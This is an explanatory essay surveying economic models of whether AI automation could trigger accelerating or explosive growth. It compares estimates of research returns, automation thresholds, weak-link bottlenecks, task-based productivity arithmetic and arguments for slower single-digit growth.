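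In an earlier draft, Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated β for chips from two growth rates. Chip technology improved by about 35% a year and research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. With λ at 1, r is 5. Research productivity fell so quickly because demand for better chips drew researchers into chip research faster than into any other field.

| Field | β | r |
|---|---|---|
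| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Individual US firms, three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The published version lowered the figure for the US economy to 3.1, which gives the r of 0.32 that Davidson and colleagues use. The ranges for firms and crops reflect different ways of measuring progress or research. For cotton, β was 2.5 on one measure, but research productivity rose on another.

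These estimates depend little on the guess that λ is 1. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 instead, they estimated that chip research productivity fell by 5.1% a year rather than 6.8%. But β shrinks in proportion to λ, so r, the ratio of λ to β, stays at about 5.

Not everyone agrees that ideas are getting harder to find. Using US census data, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. If this is right, an rA of 0.32 may be too low for ordinary research, but doubling it to 0.64 only lowers the threshold for automation everywhere from 13.3% to 12.4%.

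### Recomputing the thresholds

Davidson and colleagues put the remaining value, the returns to software research (rS), at about 1. The weights in the condition are then 1 for production, 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research, and 0.32/0.6 = 0.53 for research in the rest of the economy. If AI performs the same fraction of tasks in several sectors, the threshold for that fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the sectors' weights.

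| Where AI performs tasks | Sum of weights | Fraction of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Everywhere except hardware research | 2.53 | 39% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Production only | 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.53 | out of reach |

The production row matches the economy from the previous section in which output is proportional to capital. Fully automating production puts that economy exactly at the threshold, where growth is fast but constant. Any further contribution from automated research makes the growth rate rise.

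Hardware research accounts for two-thirds of the total weight. Suppose AI performs 13.3% of tasks everywhere and the AI workforce grows by 10%. This leads to a further increase of about 10% in the AI workforce. About 6.6 points of that increase come from better chips, 1.3 each from production and from software research, and 0.7 from other research.

Davidson and colleagues also say that automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, but the weights above give a ratio of five. Hardware research does count for about nine times as much as research in the rest of the economy. On either comparison, AI that designs chips would matter far more to this condition than AI that answers customers' questions.

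The result therefore depends heavily on rH being 5. That estimate comes from four decades in which engineers made transistors steadily smaller, and future research may not pay off as well. If rH were 2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise to 22%, and if it were 1, to 28%, which is still far from full automation.

The value of rS has little effect on the 13% threshold, which stays between 12% and 14% for any rS from 0.5 to 2. It matters much more when the acceleration has to come from software research alone. Automating half of that research would be enough if rS were 2, but even automating all of it would not be enough if rS were 0.9.

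### Faster growth below the threshold

Automation can raise growth a lot even before the sum reaches the threshold of one. Each trip around the loop then adds less than the last, but the gains still add up. If the sum is 0.5, an initial gain of 10% eventually becomes 20%, and if it is 0.9, the same gain becomes 100%.

The table below applies this to an economy whose output would grow by 3% a year without AI. It uses the same weights and assumes that the numbers of human workers and researchers grow at the same steady rate.

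| Fraction of tasks AI performs everywhere | Sum | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 4.6% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 11% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 28% |

Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, slightly less than in this simplified version. In both versions, the effect rises steeply as more tasks are automated. Going from 5% to 8% adds a couple of percentage points to growth, while going from 10% to 12% adds 17.

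An economy just below the threshold is therefore not sharply different in practice from one just above it. At 12%, growth would settle at a constant rate, but that rate would be close to what Davidson defined in 2021 as explosive growth. The economy would take a long time to reach it, because each pass through the loop adds only a little.

### Sixteen years, nine years or six

The condition determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but not how soon anyone would notice. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran simulations based on recent trends in AI and recorded how long the equations took to reach a singularity.

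| Tasks AI performs | Sum | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |

The third case is the fastest even though its sum is lower than the second's, probably because software already improves much faster than other technologies. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If AI does all the software research, most of the feedback runs through the technology that is already improving fastest.

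Automating 5% of the work in the other sectors also matters more than it seems to. Fully automating software research brings the sum to 1, which is the threshold. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.25 for hardware research, 0.05 for production and 0.03 for other research, so hardware research accounts for about three-quarters of the amount above the threshold.

These times are counted from when AI is already doing the stated fraction of the work, and they don't forecast when it will reach that point. For example, a six-year path after full automation of software research starts once that automation is complete, whether that happens in two years or twenty.

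### Why crossing the threshold may change little at first

Growth that accelerates can do so very slowly. The single-technology equation from the first section, dA/dt = A^p, makes the timing easy to calculate. If technology starts out growing at a rate g, the singularity arrives after

1/((p − 1)·g) years

Two things shorten the wait: feedback well above the threshold, and fast growth at the start.

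| Growth at the start | p = 1.05 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 10% a year | 200 years | 20 years |
| 50% a year | 40 years | 4 years |

In every case, the growth rate takes half of the total time to double. An economy that starts at 2% growth with p at 1.05 is already past the threshold, but it would still be growing by less than 4% after four centuries, and statisticians could not tell that it had passed the threshold.

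These exact figures do not apply to the network, because its several technologies have different speeds, but the same logic does. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. Their 15% scenario is only slightly above the threshold, yet it does so in just 16 years, which suggests that the simulation results depend heavily on how fast AI is already improving.

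How long each round of the feedback loop takes also matters. Better software can help with the next round of software research as soon as someone deploys it, but a better chip can't help until a factory produces it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this "generation time" as pivotal and neglected, and argues that growth towards a singularity is harder to achieve than recent economics-style models suggest.

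### What the six-year result depends on

The evidence for rS is thin. Davidson and colleagues take their returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of progress in language-model algorithms by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers several other kinds of software, including Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Between 2013 and 2024, programmers repeatedly improved Stockfish so that it could play equally well with less computation. This provides an unusually clean record of software efficiency, but Stockfish only plays chess, and part of the gain came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

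Measuring the research that went into such progress is harder still. Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people working on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the first group can grow much faster than the second, so counting only the first makes the returns to research look lower. An estimate that counts only people also overstates their contribution if some of the progress came from the computers they used to run experiments.

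In many cases, Erdil and colleagues found no measure of research effort that predicted progress better than assuming effort had no effect. This does not mean that research is useless, but the difference between an rS of 0.9 and one of 1.1, which determines whether software research can accelerate by itself, is far too small for such data to detect reliably.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that past returns to software research are too low for self-sustaining acceleration without other feedback loops. The network model includes such loops, so it can still produce acceleration at a lower rS than a model of software alone. If rS were 0.7, the third simulation would start with a sum of 1.03, just above the threshold, and what took six years could take decades.

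The timing also depends on the share of extra output that the economy invests in AI. A lower share would delay the acceleration because the economy would turn extra output into AI workers more slowly. It would not change the 13% threshold, since the investment rate does not appear in the condition.

The simulations also assume that research inputs keep growing as fast as they have recently. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Sustaining that growth requires ever larger spending until the feedback loop produces enough to fund it. Under the formula for timing, the singularity takes twice as long to arrive if technology starts out growing half as fast.

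The treatment of tasks would damage the result more than any of these problems. The baseline sets σ at one, so tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. Zeira's model made the same assumption about production and did not fit the historical record. In the baseline, AI that performs 20% of tasks keeps a weight of 20% in output however many AI workers there are. If σ were 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI workers would cut that weight to about 2.4%, far below the 13% threshold.

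Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. In an extension of the model, they find that growth can keep accelerating if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the falling weight of the old ones.

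## The case for slow acceleration: essential tasks that still need people

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, estimated how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950 and used the result to simulate the coming decades. In their simulations, AI speeds up growth, perhaps eventually without limit, but the gains stay small for a long time because output still depends on weak links, the essential tasks that people do.

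### What unlimited software would be worth

The classic example of a weak link is the O-ring, a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, cold weather made the seals brittle and the shuttle exploded, even though its other parts worked. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development. In Jones and Tonetti's version, an economy with infinite output from every task but one could still produce only as much as the last task allows.

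A short calculation gives the value of doing some tasks infinitely well. Sort all tasks into those that AI will perfect and the rest. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, as in the first section, output is

Y^ρ = a·X^ρ + b·R^ρ

where X is the output of the tasks AI will perfect, R is the output of the rest, and a and b are their weights. In a competitive economy, each group's share of spending equals its term divided by Y^ρ. If the tasks AI will perfect receive a share s of spending, then b·R^ρ equals (1 − s)·Y^ρ.

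Now let X go to infinity. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero and only the other term is left. The new output Y′ satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ, which means

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume this work makes up half of labour income, or about a third of GDP.

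| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They chose this value partly because σ should be no higher than the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which most estimates put between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.3, infinitely productive AI in every office job would make the economy 19% richer. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost would end.

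The 19% gain is probably too low even if σ is right. The formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the output of those tasks, the gain would be about 48%, which is still far from a growth explosion.

Computers are a real example of the same logic. As computing became abundant, the share of US private business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, because prices dropped faster than use grew. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen sharply. However, these figures end before the large AI investments of 2025.

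### Asking an AI tool what machines have done since 1950

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that finds sources and writes reports on them. For each sector, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as engine assembly in car making. They then asked it how much of each task machines performed at various dates, and averaged the answers.

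By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. The 81% figure may look high because the lists include only tasks that already existed by 1950. In the model, repairing a computer is part of a new way of doing an old task, not a new task.

Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because firms in the model switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. This gives

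TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Machine improvement is the average yearly rate of improvement across the tasks machines already do, and human improvement is the same average across the tasks people still do. The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and other sources of growth, such as higher-quality products.

Jones and Tonetti estimated the baseline from output per worker, which grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023 after adjustment for changes in labour's share of income. Automation raised that figure by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year contributes 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster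 than people. Across the sectors they studied, the gap ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

The productivity statistics already subtract the effect of schooling, so the finding that people have barely improved is consistent with seventy years of expanding education. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably not be much better than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

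The estimates also assume that machines tend to take over the tasks where labour costs are highest. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing, which people find easy, are often hard for machines. If that pattern holds, the assumption is reasonable and the gap is at least 3.6 points.

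They then imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. US business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, because better and better machines would have produced an abundance of the same few things. Most growth therefore came from using machines for more tasks.

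| Assumption | Machines' yearly lead over people | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (baseline) | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 points | not given |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Changing σ affects the result, but automation still accounts for most of the growth. Halving the automation rate affects the result much more. If Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated lead of machines over people would almost vanish, and the data would no longer support the conclusion that automation drove growth.

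In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That draft put machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector and found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Two months later, the figures were 3 points and 87%. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. Until then, the broad pattern deserves more trust than the 87% estimate.

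### Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or 10% by 2040

The simulations also include research. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and a richer economy spends more on finding ideas. With λ at 1 and β at 3, returns to research (r) are one-third, close to the economy-wide estimate used by Davidson and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at each task by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement.

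If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In figures from May 2026, Charles Jones put growth in this case at 13% by 2040, while the estimates for the slower case barely changed.

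The real economy did not jump to 4.2% growth in 2020, so these dates make more sense as intervals, counted from when machines throughout the economy begin to improve like computers. Growth would take about twenty years to approach 10% and almost forty to reach the singularity. If AI started this process in 2025, every date would be five years later.

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number Φ, which works like the exponent p in the earlier equation for a single technology. In the computer case, Φ is 2.06. With initial growth of 4.2%, the formula from the previous section gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22 years to the singularity. The simulation takes forty years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the weak links that machines have yet to take over.

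The slower case is closer to the threshold than one would expect from its 2.5% growth. Its Φ is 0.95, and long-run growth in income per person is Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, or 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. The economy would take a very long time to reach that rate, but even "continuing the past" ultimately leads to growth far beyond any in the historical record.

Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that links Φ to the data:

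Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

With human improvement of 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, Φ is about 0.98. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3, enough for growth to accelerate without limit. In the January draft, Φ was above one even in the case based on past patterns. So we can't tell from the model whether growth would eventually level off.

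At Φ = 1.3 and initial growth of 2%, the single-technology formula predicts a singularity in about 170 years. The two drafts disagreed about the long run, but both found that income in 2060 would be less than 20% above its old trend if automation continues at its past pace. For growth to be much faster this century, AI would have to exceed that pace, as machines do in the computer case.

### The last few percent of tasks

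History says little about the tasks that machines find hardest, so Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about them.

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's eventual share of income | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them by some date | 100% | rises without limit |
| People always do about 3% of all tasks | 0% | falls to about 0.5% a year |
| They dwindle towards zero but never disappear | about 36% | depends on Φ |

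If a few essential tasks always need people, then as machine output grows without limit, everything machines produce becomes almost free. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, and labour receives nearly all income. The strongest version of the case for explosive growth instead assumes that machines can do everything, so output is proportional to capital, and that capital keeps getting more productive.

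If fewer and fewer tasks need people, growth eventually settles at 19% a year in the case based on US business and rises without limit in the case based on computers.

If past patterns continue, all three assumptions produce almost identical growth for about 75 years, so whether some human tasks will last forever hardly matters to a forecast for this century, and growth statistics could not show whether they will. If every industry improves like computing, the three growth forecasts diverge before 2060.

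Charles Jones uses a chain of twenty links to show why the last tasks matter. At σ = 0.3, with equal spending on each link, making seventeen links infinitely strong multiplies output by about 2.3. Making nineteen infinitely strong multiplies it by 3.6, and output remains limited until the twentieth is too. To show how long the final links can take, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a driverless race in 2005.

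Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate deal. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

### Bottlenecks inside research

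Research has weak links too, so speeding it up may not get around the bottlenecks in production. A drug project needs ideas, laboratory experiments and trials in patients, and better ideas don't make patients respond faster. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, modelled a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among such tasks to make progress as fast as possible. In the examples below, σ between research tasks is 0.5, and machines, materials and buildings account for a third of research spending.

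Suppose every machine that researchers already use became infinitely productive. The laboratory could stop spending on the tasks those machines do and put its whole budget into the remaining two-thirds. Progress would speed up by a factor of (3/2)², or 2.25. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give 1.5 at the same σ. The exponent is larger here because the laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that limit its progress.

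Even a factor of 2.25 is a high estimate of AI's effect, since much of the non-labour budget pays for telescopes, particle accelerators, electricity and buildings. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by 44%.

Larger gains require AI to take over work that researchers do themselves.

| Current human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
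|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These limits apply even if machines are infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones treats AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. In this example, that requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks. Machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today if AI took over 60% of those tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it took over 80%. Broad ability therefore matters more than exceptional ability at a few tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In this model, such a country could not speed up research tenfold if more than half of the human work had to happen outside the datacentre.

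Automating more tasks also has a limited effect on its own. If machines already do half of all research tasks, taking over the rest would again speed up progress by only 2.25 times, provided they were on average no more productive than today's research machines.

In Benjamin Jones's example, if AI takes over 20% of the human tasks, research speeds up by at most 3.5 times, even if machines are infinitely productive at every task they do. The network model of Davidson and colleagues has no such ceiling, because its baseline gives research tasks a σ of one.

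That ceiling applies only to the initial speed-up for a fixed budget. In the laboratory model, faster discoveries don't increase the budget or lead to further automation, so the model can't be used to predict whether growth would keep accelerating. But it shows that an economy might need much more automation than the 13% in the network model's baseline.

The value of σ for research is uncertain. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and their results suggest a value of about 0.5 for the median field. However, they compared teams of different people, not people with different machines. Everyday experience also suggests a low value. A computer can invert a huge matrix in a minute, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

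Fields also differ in how much they depend on thinking. Benjamin Jones thinks a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments would limit it. Because the economy combines fast and slow fields, the slow ones also hold back overall progress. He calls this a "double bottleneck".

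Health works in a similar way. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than economic growth. The research would have to succeed against many diseases at once, because a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia.

Progress well short of a tenfold speed-up would still be important. Benjamin Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would rise about fiftyfold over the next 150 years. At the old rate, they would rise about fifteenfold.

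### Slow benefits and fast harms

Charles Jones argues in his 2026 essay that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay the benefits. Output can't rise much until almost every link in the chain improves, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system with superhuman skill at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab long before robots can rewire a house.

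In the earlier production function, if software is 2% of GDP and σ is 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by 0.9%, but losing 90% of it would cut output by about half. The actual loss could be smaller because people would find some ways to cope, or larger because a sudden failure could leave them less time to adapt than the model assumes. An essential input can therefore be worth far more to an attacker than its share of GDP suggests.

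Jones therefore sees slow growth as time to prepare, though not necessarily much time. In his February 2026 slides, he compares a possible 1% risk of death from AI with what people pay to avoid other dangers. US policy typically values preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. This simple calculation doesn't account for how effective the spending would be, but Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion, on AI safety.

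## The case for growth below ten percent over the next fifteen years

Jones and Tonetti attribute slow growth to the tasks that machines leave to people. Other economists expect single-digit growth over the next decade or so for different reasons. Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers, and got a gain of less than 1% over ten years. Ben Moll and Alex Imas think AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but doubt that the rest of the economy can keep up.

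### One formula and two answers

Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a piece of accounting. If AI makes a task 10% cheaper, and the task accounts for 2% of the economy's costs, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Adding this up over all tasks gives

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to automate × cost saving × labour's part of the cost

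The calculation includes the last factor because AI is assumed to save labour, which is only part of a task's cost. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year with different inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs next to Acemoglu's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
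| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's part of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are only 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's, but multiplied together they make the result ten times as large. Once investment has caught up with the better technology, growth in output per worker would rise from 2% a year to about 2.1% on Acemoglu's numbers and 3.1% on Aghion and Bunel's.

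Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, which is the product of his first two inputs. Cunningham (2025) lists the 4.6% figure in a compendium of growth forecasts, next to Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's figure of 18% growth in a scenario with human-level AI.

### Which inputs AI progress has overtaken

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The 20% came from an assessment of which tasks language models could help with, the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early writing and customer-service assistants. Those assistants helped a person who still did the job. AI agents now finish many software tasks by themselves, so 27% is too low a saving for that kind of work, and 20% is too small a share of tasks.

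The share that is profitable to automate is harder to judge, because it depends on firms as well as on AI. In a comment for the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a survey of economists, Acemoglu wrote that applications able to raise productivity did not exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. AI progress has made the claim about applications outdated, but not the one about adoption. Acemoglu wrote in October 2026 that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities" (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

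Suppose AI can now do 60% of tasks and saves 80% of the labour cost of each. If firms find only 23% of those tasks worth automating, as Acemoglu assumed, total factor productivity rises by about 6% in ten years. If they automate all of them, it rises by 27%. When AI is this capable, the productivity gain depends mostly on how many of those tasks firms automate.

However, the formula could not produce double-digit growth however capable AI became. Even with the first three inputs at 100%, the gain would be 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. The method works for small savings because it weights each task by what people spend on it today. It does not account for extra output paying for more AI workers. It also leaves out some of the channels in Acemoglu's broader model that *Contra Acemoglu on AI* describes, such as better performance at tasks machines already do and new products that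 create work for people. Acemoglu's 0.66% is therefore an estimate of what early AI tools might add, and is of little use for predicting growth in an economy where AI replaces most workers.

### Why textbook theory allows double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) challenge predictions that it will. They cite Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule out such growth. Even a modified version of the Solow model, which is taught to undergraduates and assumes that an economy saves a fixed fraction of its income, can produce a short growth explosion because labour no longer limits output, as in the AI-worker models.

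A Solow economy may speed up only slowly after automation. Consider one with a constant workforce, capital worth three times annual output, a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5% and TFP growth of 1.2% a year. Suppose 88% of its tasks are automated overnight, with no immediate gain in output. In Zeira's version of the model, growth starts at about 4% a year and is still only 5% after fifteen years, because the economy has to build the extra machines out of its savings. Growth takes more than a century to pass 9%, and eventually approaches 1.2/(1 − 0.88), or 10%.

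Double-digit growth within fifteen years would need a source such as very cheap AI workers, much faster technological progress, or a large one-off gain from automation that arrives quickly. If automation quadrupled output, growth would average 32% a year over five years, 9.7% over fifteen or 4.7% over thirty.

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year for thirty years would make people a hundred times as rich. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by year fifteen takes 6.1% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes about 25% a year.

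This is a useful check on careless estimates, but people judge which incomes are plausible from their experience of 2% growth. Someone in 1700 would probably have rejected today's incomes on the same grounds.

Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5% a year a "much more reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

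### Five assumptions

In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

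A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the assumptions aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But AI that could automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too, and firms that saw it coming would have good reason to invest.

Not every item on the list is strictly necessary for double-digit growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth exceeded 30% with technology held fixed, as long as an AI worker cost about $15,000. So the list describes one demanding route, and doubts about a single item don't rule out other routes.

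### How fast automation spreads

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. A company that buys an AI system still has to reorganise its work around it, and other companies may wait to see whether that helps.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI researchers extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. AI is unusually easy to use in software because the work is already digital and a program can often test the result. A hospital or a building site would have to change much more to use it. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Economists may also be extrapolating from what they know, including 150 years of steady growth data. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the long stalemate more to the two sides'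 starting beliefs than to what they think about AI.

Potlogea and Ho reported a year earlier that growth in the GATE model exceeds 20% when only 30% of tasks are automated. This is a good answer to the "economy-wide" part of the assumption, but not to the "fast" part, because the model leaves out delays in adoption.

### Spending on what machines produce

GDP statistics weight each product by how much people spend on it, so an industry can grow very quickly and still add less and less to GDP growth. Suppose an industry receives 10% of all spending and its output grows by 20% a year. At the prices people paid at the start of the year, it adds 2 points to GDP growth. If its prices also fall by 30% a year, spending on it shrinks by 16% a year, and after a decade the same 20% growth adds only about 0.4 points.

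For growth to stay high, people must keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap. Moll and Imas list what they could spend on instead: messy jobs that are hard to automate, "relational" goods that people want from another person, scarce physical inputs, and anything else that consumers want but machines can't fully produce. These are weak links on the demand side. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely about how seriously such bottlenecks would constrain growth.

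People might also supply less of the scarce work. Working hours have fallen as countries have become richer. If nurses and electricians worked fewer hours as their wages rose sharply, output from the remaining human tasks would fall just as those tasks became the bottleneck.

The assumption is less plausible for cheap robots than for cheap software. Robots could take over many messy jobs and dig up more of the scarce inputs. The main remaining limit on growth would then be goods that people want other people to provide. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that people would spend a large enough share of their money on such goods to stop explosive growth.

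### Buyers, investors and cyberattacks

Moll and Imas argue that adding AI to an economy differs from adding a million new workers, partly in its effect on demand. Human workers would spend most of their wages, while an AI worker's income goes to its owner, who may already have most of what money can buy. Noahpinion's *Roundup #80* raises the possibility that people in developed countries are becoming satisfied, so that even a "godlike" AI could create only a limited number of new things they would value.

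Weak consumer demand would not necessarily stop growth. If owners saved their income and firms invested it in more machines, output would grow faster, as in the earlier example of an economy saving 50% instead of 25%. Weak demand could stop growth only if firms also stopped investing, perhaps because they expected nobody to buy what the machines make.

AI companies are investing heavily. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from the size of this investment that firms expect a productivity boom, though the firms could be wrong. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model of such spending. Outside the model's transformative and singularity scenarios, the AI sector grows from about 3% of GDP to 8% by 2030 and adds about 5% to GDP. That exceeds the estimates from task arithmetic, but it adds little more than 1 percentage point a year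 to growth.

Spending on AI has so far added little to measured output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI, so they don't indicate how much AI will eventually add, but they do show that part of today's growth could disappear if share prices fell. The labour economist Gad Levanon expects a second wave of spending, on products such as AI tutors, robots and driverless trucks. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), he forecasts growth of 3 to 4% a year through 2031 if the economy avoids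 a recession.

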